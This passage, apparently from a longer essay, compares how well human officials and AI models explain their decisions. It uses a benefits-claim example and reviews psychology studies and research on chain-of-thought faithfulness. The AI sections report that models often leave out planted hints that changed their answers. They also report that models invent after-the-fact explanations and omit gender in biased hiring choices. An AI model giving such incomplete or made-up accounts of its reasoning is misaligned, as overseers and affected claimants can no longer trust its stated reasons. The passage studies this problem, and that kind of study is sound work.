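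Imagine that someone swaps two files on the benefits officer's desk, and she explains at length why she refused a claim that she had actually approved. Her explanation is made up, but she may have approved the claim for the reasons the rules require. The experiment therefore gives us no reason to doubt the approval. However, people can explain a choice they never made as sincerely, and in as much detail, as one they did make, so it is a mistake for a tribunal to believe an officer because she sounds sure of herself.

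### Comparing what people say with what they choose

By the 2010s, many psychologists thought that unconscious processes shaped most decisions. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks examined this view against three large bodies of research, including studies in which people combine several pieces of information into a single judgement. They argued that the research had not established any significant role for unconscious influences. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, their reply to commentators, Shanks and Newell explained that they wanted to question the common belief that such influences often bias our decisions. Some commentators agreed that there was no good evidence for an intelligent unconscious that does our thinking, but warned against concluding that unconscious influences never occur.

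This critique shifts the burden of proof. Someone may leave an influence out of her explanation because she never noticed it, because she forgot it, or because she thought the question was about something else, and only the first supports the sceptics. Still, flaws in the evidence that people are ignorant of their own reasons do not show that they know them. To show that, researchers have to measure what drove a set of choices and compare it with what people say drove them.

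Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), did this for choices between options with several features, such as rental homes. They used people's choices to infer how much each feature counted. An invented example shows how.

Suppose a woman is choosing between flats that differ only in monthly rent and distance from work. Rents run from £600 to £1,000 and distances from 0 to 10 kilometres. Put both on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that a rent of £700 scores 0.75 and a distance of 8 kilometres scores 0.2. Assume that she values a flat by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. If the weight on rent is *w* and the two weights add up to 1, the weight on distance is 1 − *w*. She now makes two choices:

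| Cheaper flat (scores) | Nearer flat (scores) | She takes | Weight on rent must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| £700, 8 km (0.75 and 0.2) | £900, 2 km (0.25 and 0.8) | the cheaper | above 0.55 |
| £700, 9 km (0.75 and 0.1) | £800, 3 km (0.5 and 0.7) | the nearer | below 0.71 |

In the first choice, the cheaper flat is ahead by 0.5 on rent and behind by 0.6 on distance. She takes it, so 0.5*w* must be greater than 0.6(1 − *w*), which puts *w* above 0.55. In the second choice, the cheaper flat is ahead by only 0.25 on rent and again behind by 0.6 on distance. She turns it down, so 0.25*w* must be less than 0.6(1 − *w*), which puts *w* below 0.71. Her weight on rent therefore lies between 0.55 and 0.71. Her report fits these choices if she says that rent counted for about 65 per cent and distance for 35, but not if she says that distance mattered most.

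Participants in the real experiments made 100 choices between pairs of options with nine features each, and then rated how much each feature had counted. People are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers used a computer to find the weights that best fitted each person's choices. They also allowed for shortcuts, such as looking only at the rent, treating every feature one cares about as equally important, or noticing only which flat is better on each feature and not by how much. Earlier research had assumed that everyone weighs and adds like the woman in the example, but only 40 per cent of these participants did. Assuming the wrong procedure can make an accurate report look false.

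For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine stated weights and the nine inferred ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of rented homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had considered only one feature, which is easy to report. Leaving them out lowered the averages for homes to 0.75 and 0.82, so they do not explain the high correlations. Reports of shortcuts were less accurate. Between 35 and 47 per cent of participants identified the right combination, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

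These correlations are much higher than specialists expected. When Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, the average prediction was 0.44 and the highest was 0.80, which only three people gave.

High correlations are still consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's theory, which predicted that people would be accurate about causes that are both noticeable and plausible, such as a rent printed in a table. Nisbett and Wilson thought this accuracy came from general beliefs that an outsider shares, and Morris and colleagues tested that claim. They showed each participant's choices to an observer, who earned a bonus for accurately working out how the participant had made them. The observers did fairly well, but the participants did better. The participants' average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and by 0.25 for films, although nobody had paid them to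 be accurate.

The people who made the choices may have had other advantages, such as knowing from past experience that they hate small homes. Morris and colleagues do not claim to have ruled this out, but they think it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate about themselves, and observers of a similar age and background were no better at judging them. The results are good evidence that people know something about their own choices that a well-informed outsider does not, but weaker evidence about how they know it.

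It is uncertain how far this carries over to a benefits office. The participants saw every feature set out in a table, had little at stake and knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. An officer who works through a checklist of documents is in a similar position and may well report accurately how much each document counted. But the checklist would not include an influence such as a claimant's cheerful voice on the telephone. Researchers can infer weights only for features that they include in their analysis, so an influence that nobody thought of, like the position of the stockings, would be missing from both the inferred and the reported weights. Morris and colleagues also warn that people may not want to know about their social biases or admit them. The influences that an honest officer is most likely to miss are therefore among those that a claimant has most reason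 to worry about.

Accuracy also varied from person to person, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. No measure the researchers tried reliably predicted it, including questionnaires about how much insight people think they have into themselves. We therefore cannot identify the reliable officers by asking them whether they know their own reasons. We would have to compare the reasons they give with a long run of their decisions, as researchers can also do with a model.

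### Reasons that become true later

Even if people often misreport what moved them, they may still differ from machines in what they do after giving a reason. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, rejects the equal-opacity argument because it treats a reason only as a description of the past. He argues that when people give a reason, they also commit themselves to thinking and acting in line with it, which can make a false report true of their later decisions.

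His example is a recruiter who rejects an applicant and says the CV showed too little relevant work experience. If she soon makes decisions that conflict with this reason, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency rather than conclude that experience only sometimes counts for her. People learn while growing up to act consistently with what they say, partly to avoid such criticism, so she will tend to apply her stated standard from then on. Lack of experience will therefore play a part in later rejections even if it played none in the first. Philosophers call this effect "mindshaping" because talking about our own minds helps to form them.

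Peters contrasts this with a system that predicts whether a convict will reoffend, and a separate program, such as LIME, that explains the predictions. Suppose age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, and the system relies on ethnicity but the program gives age as the reason. The explanation will fit many cases because of the correlation, but it will remain false until a programmer finds the error. A person who gave age as her reason would tend to start taking age into account, whereas the explaining program has no such influence on the predicting system. Peters adds that giving the program this influence would be self-defeating. People use a complex system because they expect it to be more accurate than a simple rule, and they would lose that advantage by forcing it to follow a simplified explanation of its own predictions.

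He claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones, especially in fields such as medicine and law, where colleagues check each other's decisions. He accepts that weakness of will can stop people from acting on their stated reasons. He also knows of no study that directly compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

#### The follow-up studies

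Peters relies partly on later research into choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the card trick and then asked participants to choose between the same faces and rate them a second time. After a swap, participants were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected but had been led to defend, and they rated it higher than before.

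In a similar experiment on politics, which Peters describes, Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy statement, then gave some of them false feedback that made a rating in favour of the statement look like support for the opposite claim. Many did not notice and defended a view they had not expressed. The change in attitude could last at least a week, especially in people who had given reasons for the view.

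These results support only part of Peters's argument. Choosing the same face again shows that people stick to a choice they think they made, but his argument requires them to stick to the *reason* they gave for it. A man who says he chose a woman for her dark hair would have to start favouring dark hair in faces he has never seen. Similarly, the benefits officer would have to apply her standard about specialists' reports to the next claimant's file. If she only becomes more attached to her refusal, the effect works against the person she refused.

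It is also unclear whether commitment to others produces the effect. People might instead adjust their preferences to whatever they believe they have chosen. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) report in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if they had reached them through a wrong movement, and that these mistaken rejections also changed their later preferences. The political study is better evidence for Peters, because attitudes lasted longest in people who had given reasons. But someone who has just thought of three good arguments for a policy may keep supporting it because she finds them convincing, not because she feels bound by what she said.

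Peters also argues from everyday life that if people were usually wrong about why they decide as they do, they would find it hard to live up to their stated reasons, and others would constantly complain about their inconsistency. Such complaints are fairly rare, so he infers that stated reasons are mostly reliable.

But people can complain only about an inconsistency they can see. A recruiter's colleagues may see dozens of her decisions, while a benefit claimant normally sees one letter. Complaints will also be rare when everybody makes the same mistake about why people act, because a false reason will then seem right to everyone. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Participants persistently denied that the presence of others had influenced them. People who only heard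 the experiments described also predicted that the presence of others would not affect anyone.

#### The decision already made

If Peters is right about the officer, her stated reasons have become an excellent guide to her decisions. She refused the warehouse worker because of a cheerful voice but wrote "insufficient medical evidence", and she has since asked every claimant for a specialist's report. Her stated reasons still don't explain the first refusal. Peters doesn't claim that they do, since he says that people cannot change the cause of a past decision.

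Self-regulation may even make the past harder to discover. If an auditor infers the officer's weights from this month's files, he will find that the missing report counts heavily, just as she says. He may conclude that it counted in the warehouse worker's case too, and the officer may sincerely agree. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson report, Daryl Bem and a colleague had people write essays against their own opinions. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, those whose opinions had moved towards the essay said they had held their new opinion all along. To learn what produced the refusal, an auditor therefore needs files from before the officer gave her reason, or at least from about the same time.

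Peters has another argument that does concern how decisions come about. Many of an expert's intuitions began as conscious reasoning. A medical student learns why certain symptoms call for a test, applies the rule deliberately for years, and eventually sees that the test is needed without working through the reasons. She may have forgotten them, so her decision is opaque even to herself, but it still comes from good reasons that other doctors have examined. Peters thinks this makes her opacity less worrying than that of a model, which finds correlations in data largely on its own.

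This is plausible for well-trained experts, but people absorb prejudices the same way, as Peters acknowledges. Neither the doctor nor her patient can tell from the strength of a hunch whether it comes from medical school or from a stereotype. A model that learns from her old decisions may also pick up patterns from her training, both good and bad. Knowing how experts acquired their intuitions can give us some reason to trust their profession, but it doesn't show what decided a particular case.

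#### The person already refused

Even if the officer invented the reason she gave, the warehouse worker may still benefit from the officer's commitment to it, because the worker can hold her to it by sending in a specialist's report. A false reason can lead to a correct decision, provided the officer takes what she said seriously.

This depends on the claimant being able to act on the reason. If the reason is "insufficient medical evidence", she can send more, but if it is "the claimant does not seem credible", she has almost nothing to send. It also depends on the officer not looking for a new excuse. An officer who still remembers the cheerful voice may read the specialist's report with suspicion and decide that it is out of date, and someone who is good at inventing one reason can probably invent another. Even if the officer is consistent later, that does not repay the claimant for the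 months she
went without benefit. If she wants compensation because the original decision was improper, she needs evidence of what caused it.

Future claimants gain more, because they or an adviser can read the officer's past letters and prepare their files accordingly. But her commitment helps them only if she also decides their claims or the agency treats her stated reason as its own rule. An agency could adopt such a rule for a model too, by having staff check each refusal against the reasons in earlier letters and correct the model when they conflict. Peters limits his argument to comparing one person with one automated system, so it does not cover such combinations of people and machines. He is also writing about systems in which one program decides and another explains, so his argument does not directly settle cases where a single model does both.

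## Experiments on whether language models report what moved them

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can both make a decision and explain it. The benefits agency could give such a model the warehouse worker's file and get back a refusal with reasons. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. Many recent models also write out their working before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can check whether it is one by giving a model the same question twice and changing only one thing, which psychologists can never quite do with people.

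### Planted hints

In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then read the chain of thought to see whether the model gives the hint as a reason.

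Suppose researchers ask a model 100 questions and a hint changes 40 of its answers. They set the other 60 aside, because a model has no reason to report a hint that made no difference. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 10 of the 40 cases, the model's faithfulness score is 10/40, or 25 per cent. Some researchers also allow for chance. If 8 of the 40 answers would have changed to the hinted option anyway, the hint accounts for only 32, and the score rises to 10/32, or about 31 per cent.

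*CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, uses only wrong hints, and only on questions that the model answers correctly without them, so a switch to a wrong answer is unlikely to be the model's own mistake. This makes the test more precise than the stocking experiment, which could not identify which shoppers were influenced by position.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed models worked examples in which the correct answer always came in the same position, or added an answer from a supposed expert. The models followed these cues, but their chains of thought gave other reasons for the answers. Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), then tested models trained to produce long chains of thought. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that,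 in these tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. The results varied a good deal with what the hint claimed:

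| What the added text claimed | Answers it changed | Chain of thought credited it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

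The models acknowledged hints that amounted to cheating most often and hints that applied social pressure least often. In a benefits office, social pressure is the more likely problem. A colleague's note in the file saying "I'd refuse this one" is much more like the professor's opinion than like a stolen answer key.

The models also ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size explained little of the difference. Later results are no more reassuring. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested two small models in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* and measured 22.5 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and 12 per cent for Google's Gemma-4-12B.

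A 2026 replication on thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, found that all of them sometimes followed wrong hints, although Anthropic has said that its recent models follow planted hints too rarely for the test to be informative. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most and rarely mentioned it. But OpenAI releases only summaries of their chains of thought, and the summaries may have left out such mentions.

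The same replication found that models were less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was right than when it was wrong. The typical gap was 34 percentage points. Excluding questions that a model could sometimes answer correctly without help reduced the gap to 19 points, but all thirty models still showed one. Tests that use only wrong hints may therefore overstate how often models acknowledge what influenced them. An improper influence often favours an answer that is easy to defend on other grounds, as when a claimant's postcode counts against her but her claim also has little evidence to support it.

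No single percentage measures how faithful a model is. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported for the same model. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that the judge applied a broader standard. The choice of judge clearly affects the rate. When Young searched for telltale phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 53.9 to 97.3. Judges disagree about whether a chain of thought counts as faithful if it mentions the professor and then argues for C as if nobody had suggested it. The studies all found that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

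The warehouse worker would normally see only the letter, which corresponds to the model's final answer, and not the chain of thought. Young searched both parts for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A word search is a crude measure, but a gap this large is unlikely to be an artefact. Part of the opacity in these cases comes from non-disclosure, and the agency could reduce it by keeping the chain of thought and giving it to the tribunal. But stated reasoning can become less reliable as a check when developers train a model further, so a good score for one version cannot be assumed to hold for the next.

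### What an omission shows

Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. Suppose the model refuses the claim and cites only the lack of a specialist's report. If both the missing report and the postcode counted against the claimant, the explanation is incomplete. If only the postcode counted, it is also unsound. The hint test detects omissions, but it cannot by itself show that the reasons a model gave did not influence its answer.

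Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test because a model's computation involves a vast number of simultaneous steps, and any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave most of them out. They first reproduced the familiar result in three small models, where at least 80 per cent of the answers that a hint had changed came with no mention of the hint. They then replaced each of those chains of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one, so the text had influenced some answers even though it left out the hint. They also found that a hint could alter the chain of thought, which in turn altered the answer. Much the same happened with the shopper who preferred the last pair of stockings because it looked sheerest.

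Zaman and Srivastava also argue, less convincingly, that the single explanations in the usual test were often merely incomplete. They generated many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in 16 would mention the hint. For the professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 90 per cent. But a model that mentions the hint in only one explanation out of ten will mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 81 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81. They point out that extra attempts made little difference for some other hints, so the rise is not automatic, but that would also happen if the models almost never mentioned those hints. In any case, the claimant gets only one letter, so it does not help her that fifteen others might have included the truth.

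Whether incompleteness matters depends on what is missing. A refusal letter need not list everything that affected the decision, but it should not omit a factor that the agency had no right to consider. Luo and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work by Matton and others, who asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, one aged 54 and the other 26. When the younger candidate was a woman and the older one a man, the model chose her in 74 per cent of trials, and one of its explanations cited her problem-solving skills. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now the woman, in 70 per cent of trials, and one explanation cited her age and experience. None of the explanations mentioned gender. Each reason was relevant to the job, so a rejected candidate who saw only one explanation could not have found anything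 wrong with it.

### Explanations after the fact

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a clear case of a model making up an explanation when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the sum and another calculated its last digit, 5, which together gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

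Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, independently reached a compatible result. They found that three mid-sized models represented numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating it, like the hands of a clock. This proposed method is also nothing like carrying the 1, but they did not ask the models how they added.

Claude most likely described carrying because its training text contained many descriptions of that method and none of the one the model had developed. If so, it answered as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, by giving a generally accepted account of how such things happen. The school method is still a good reason to believe that the sum is 95, although the model did not use it to reach that answer.

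The same kind of tracing can also confirm an explanation. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that it had used the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as written in its chain of thought. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not compute, and suggested an answer, it fitted its steps to that answer.

A model that writes a refusal letter after deciding is in the same position as Claude when it explained how it did its sum. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested such explanations on a larger scale. The experiment added a sentence to each question saying that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. This raised the rate at which three small models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert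 in at most 1.8 per cent of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

These figures are far below most of those for chains of thought, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models and hints differed. Eftekharizadeh points out that an explanation of this kind comes from a separate computation, which starts from the question and the answer already given. That computation need not use whatever produced the answer. An agency that wants faithful letters should at least not wait until after the answer to ask for the reasons.

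### Evidence of self-knowledge

Models can nevertheless report some facts about themselves that they could not have guessed from general beliefs. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues generated random preferences, such as how much natural light should count compared with quiet surroundings. They trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to these preferences, without ever describing the preferences in words. They then asked the models how much each feature counted and compared the replies with how much it actually counted in the models' choices, as psychologists have done with people. The reports were fairly accurate, and training the models to make such reports improved their accuracy, even about choices that had not been part of the training.

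The preferences were random, so popular opinion about what makes a good flat would not have helped the model report them. This is strong evidence that the reports drew on something specific to the model. The evidence has the same limitation as the human studies, because the features were all in plain view. A model that can report how much weight it gave to natural light may still miss the influence of a professor's opinion or a postcode.

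Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can find patterns in them that correspond to concepts. Lindsey added the pattern for a concept, such as oceans, while the model was working on something unrelated, and then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. *Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines the claim in other models, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings.

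A success rate of one in five is well above chance, because there are a great many concepts to guess from. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found that models in such experiments never reported an injection when there had not been one. The detections are therefore real, but the models' descriptions of them are less dependable. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment in large models with public parameters and found that they could often detect that something was unusual without being able to identify it. The models then tended to name a common, concrete thing, such as an apple. A benefits officer with the same ability could sense that something had interfered with her decision but would tend to blame the wrong thing.

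Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Models often disowned the word, but they were more likely to accept it as their own if he had also added the pattern for that word to the activations from before the reply. This suggests that the models were checking the word against a trace of what they had been about to write, a kind of check that many people failed to make with the swapped photographs. It also shows that someone with access to the activations can fake the trace.

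*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, may help explain why models can report some things and not others. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the team measured each activation pattern's average effect, across many contexts, on what the model later wrote, and so identified the concepts the model was ready to put into words. They argue that these concepts form a small privileged set, which the model can report and use in flexible reasoning, while most of its processing happens outside that set.

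The idea comes from the global neuronal workspace, a theory of human consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, who work on that theory, place the reportable set in a band of the model's intermediate layers (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this set with the brain activity that a person can describe and control, as opposed to the activity of circuits that adjust posture or breathing.

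If this is right, people and models are opaque to themselves in a similar way, able to report some of their states but not many others. Claude may be unable to report how it adds two numbers, much as we are unable to report how we recognize a face. But a concept can be available to report without having caused the decision. The word "postcode", for example, might be available simply because it appears in the file.

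Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) would resist any talk of self-knowledge here. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, they hold that language models only continue text in statistically likely ways, and that where people monitor their own thinking, models have forced confidence and hallucination instead. Experiments with injected concepts are hard to reconcile with the claim that models do no monitoring at all, though they do not show that models have beliefs.

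### Whether a stated reason binds later answers

Peters argued that people tend to live up to the reasons they give. A language model might do something similar within a single conversation, because its earlier reason is part of the text that shapes its next answer. Nothing carries over to a separate conversation unless somebody supplies the text again or trains the model on it. If the agency's model refuses one claimant for lack of a specialist's report and then handles the next claim in a new conversation, its parameters are the same as before it gave that reason.

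Models can be swayed by claims about what they said earlier. One of Young's hints falsely told the model that it had chosen a particular wrong option in an earlier conversation. The models switched to that option in 650 of 5,976 attempts, or about 11 per cent, and they acknowledged this influence less often than any other. Like the follow-up studies of choice blindness, however, this result shows attachment to an answer but not to a reason.

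Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave models a question and short profiles of several possible answers, then asked which one they had ruled out and what was missing from its profile. He then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. A small model from Meta chose one of the two and said it had ruled out another film, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length made no difference.

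The model applied its reason consistently, but the reason was bad because *The Hole in the Wall* was not one of the two films in the question. The value of such consistency depends on how good the reason is.

The results pointed the same way over 387 such cases in three models. Where only one of the two sentences changed the model's choice, it was the relevant one about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. But the effect did not clearly appear when Rastogi tried three other models, or when he gave the original models six options instead of four. His strongest result was that even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when he added it to the profile the model had criticised than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned. Also, in about 32 per cent of the rejections that named a specific gap, the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing, whereas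 the claimant whose report was waiting in the scanning queue received a reason that fitted the file the officer saw.

In a related test, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text themselves so that their answer to it would change, and then checked whether it did. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in the success rate. Young found no such pattern for planted hints, so a model may become better at saying what would change its answer without becoming more likely to disclose what influenced it.

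Luo and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation helps to predict its other answers. They asked a second model to predict how the first would answer a related question, sometimes showing it the first model's explanation and sometimes only the answer. The score is the fraction of the predictor's errors that explanations remove, so raising its accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent would score 0.25, and lowering it from 60 to 52 per cent would score −0.2. Gemma scored −0.19, which means its explanations made the predictions worse. Qwen scored −0.08, too close to zero to tell whether its explanations helped or hurt. Luo and colleagues chose questions on which a hint had changed the answer, so these scores describe the models at their least faithful. Still, a claimant's adviser preparing new files would do better to ignore such explanations than to rely on them.

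Luo and colleagues then tried to make the answer fit the explanation, using a procedure run from outside the model. A second model lists the pieces of information in the question and removes those that the explanation does not credit. The first model answers the edited question in a new conversation. On the questions with hints, the correlation between how much a piece of information affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma.

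If the agency did this with the warehouse worker's claim, it would delete her postcode because the letter did not mention it, and run the file again. This avoids most of the difficulty that Peters saw in forcing a complex system to obey a simplified explanation, because the model can still use the information its explanation mentions in complicated ways. But the procedure might delete something relevant that the model failed to mention, and deleting a postcode achieves little if the doctor's letterhead gives the address of a clinic in the same street. It also replaces the original decision instead of explaining it, though that may be enough for a claimant who mainly wants a fair decision.

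### Access to brains and to models

No scanner records everything that happened in the officer's brain while she read the file, and nobody can restore her brain to its state that morning. An engineer who has kept a copy of the model can repeat the refusal any number of times, remove one item at a time, and change the model's activations while it runs. In Rastogi's experiments, the model gave its original answer in all 1,264 unedited repeats.

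Rastogi got such perfect agreement by having the models always choose the most likely next piece of text. In ordinary use, models choose partly at random, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as conclusive evidence about an explanation. So an investigator would have to run the warehouse worker's file many times with her postcode and many times without it, and compare the refusal rates. The investigator would also need the version of the model that the agency used at the time.

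Researchers can read a model's internal numbers without understanding them. Eftekharizadeh distinguishes several claims that researchers tend to conflate. Information may be present inside a model, a few components may seem to account for its effect, and altering them may change the output, even if the model did not use the information in the way researchers suppose.

One of his experiments shows how easy the mistake is to make. He looked for traces of the false expert's opinion in the computation that produced the explanation, and in one model he found a pattern that tracked the opinion almost perfectly. Altering the pattern changed what the model was about to write, which could be mistaken for proof that the explanation drew on the expert's opinion. However, a pattern built in the same way from scrambled labels, which could carry no information about which option the expert had favoured,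 produced between 61 and 76 per cent of the same effect. A fourth model passed one of his tests, though flaws in the comparison made even that result hard to interpret. He concludes that nobody has yet established whether such explanations draw on the real cause.

For the benefits claim, the cruder method of changing the input is therefore more dependable. If the refusal rate falls when an investigator changes only the postcode, the postcode mattered, and the investigator does not need to interpret the numbers inside the model to establish this. But like the methods used on people, it detects only influences that somebody thinks to test.

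The ability to rerun a model is not obviously a difference in kind, because it depends on the instruments and copies investigators happen to have. If they could one day read an officer's brain well enough to say what moved her, they would not need to rerun her decision. For now, though, it undermines the claim that AI systems must be excused because people are just as opaque, since a model's owners can often supply evidence from reruns and people cannot supply it about themselves.

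The warehouse worker cannot run the comparison herself, because the contractor has the model and the agency has the file. Neither has to run it for her unless a rule or tribunal requires it.

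## Surveys of how people view human and machine opacity

People expect more transparency from machines than from other people. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) argue that this is partly because we think we understand how judges, recruiters and doctors make decisions, when in fact they are black boxes too.

The *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* describe three initial experiments, each with about 200 participants, to check that the double standard exists. Half the participants read about a judge assessing a car thief's risk of reoffending, a recruiter screening video interviews, or a radiologist examining scans. The other half read about an algorithm doing one of these jobs. Participants then rated how far the decision-maker should have to explain the decision, with 7 as the strongest demand.

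The average was 5.79 for the sentencing algorithm and 5.17 for the judge, 5.66 and 4.73 in recruiting, and 5.77 and 5.43 in medicine. Divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary, these gaps are 0.59, 0.73 and 0.36, where 0.5 counts as a medium-sized difference. Even the lowest average, 4.73 for the recruiter, is above the midpoint of the scale, so these participants wanted explanations from both people and machines, and somewhat more from machines.

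### The illusion of understanding

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. In three further experiments, each with about 400 online participants, Bonezzi and colleagues used this tendency to test how well people think they understand decisions. Some participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 straight away. Others first explained in detail how the judge or algorithm reached a decision, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know.

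| Task | Human, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Explaining lowered confidence about both humans and algorithms, but more so about humans. The judge's lead over the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19, and the recruiter's from 1.77 to 0.80. The extra fall for humans was small by psychologists' usual standards, accounting for 2 or 3 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

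*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 participants, in which people overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions. In an early presentation of the work, having people explain how a doctor checks skin scans for cancer lowered their rating of their own understanding from 5.08 to 4.52, while having them explain how an algorithm does it lowered the rating only from 3.99 to 3.83. Cadario and colleagues conclude that people avoid medical algorithms both because algorithms seem hard to understand and because doctors seem easier to understand than they are.

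The fall in participants' confidence measures the illusion only indirectly, because nobody compared their explanations with how actual judges decide. According to *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion. Some of the fall may therefore reflect general humility, and ratings that started higher also had more room to fall.

### Projection

Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion comes partly from projection, the habit of working out what others think by asking what we would think in their place. People project more onto those who seem similar to them. Someone who imagines reading a prisoner's file may assume that a judge looks for much the same things she would. She is less likely to assume this of an algorithm, because it seems less like her.

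To test this, the researchers told half of another 400 participants that ordinary people are good at judging who will reoffend, and told the other half that they are bad at it. Those told that people are good at it felt they understood both their own judgement and the judge better (4.64 against 3.76 for the judge), but did not feel they understood the algorithm better (3.96 against 3.99). Across the experiment, participants' sense of understanding their own judgement correlated at 0.76 with their sense of understanding the judge's and at 0.48 with their sense of understanding the algorithm's.

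In a further experiment, some participants wrote about how they differed from a radiologist before rating how well they understood one. Their average rating was 3.25, compared with 4.17 for those who had not done the exercise. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm did not reliably change how well participants thought they understood it.

This is good evidence that people use themselves as a guide to other people, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so. If ordinary people find a task easy, they can reasonably infer that a judge does it in a way they would recognise, but they can infer little about how software does it.

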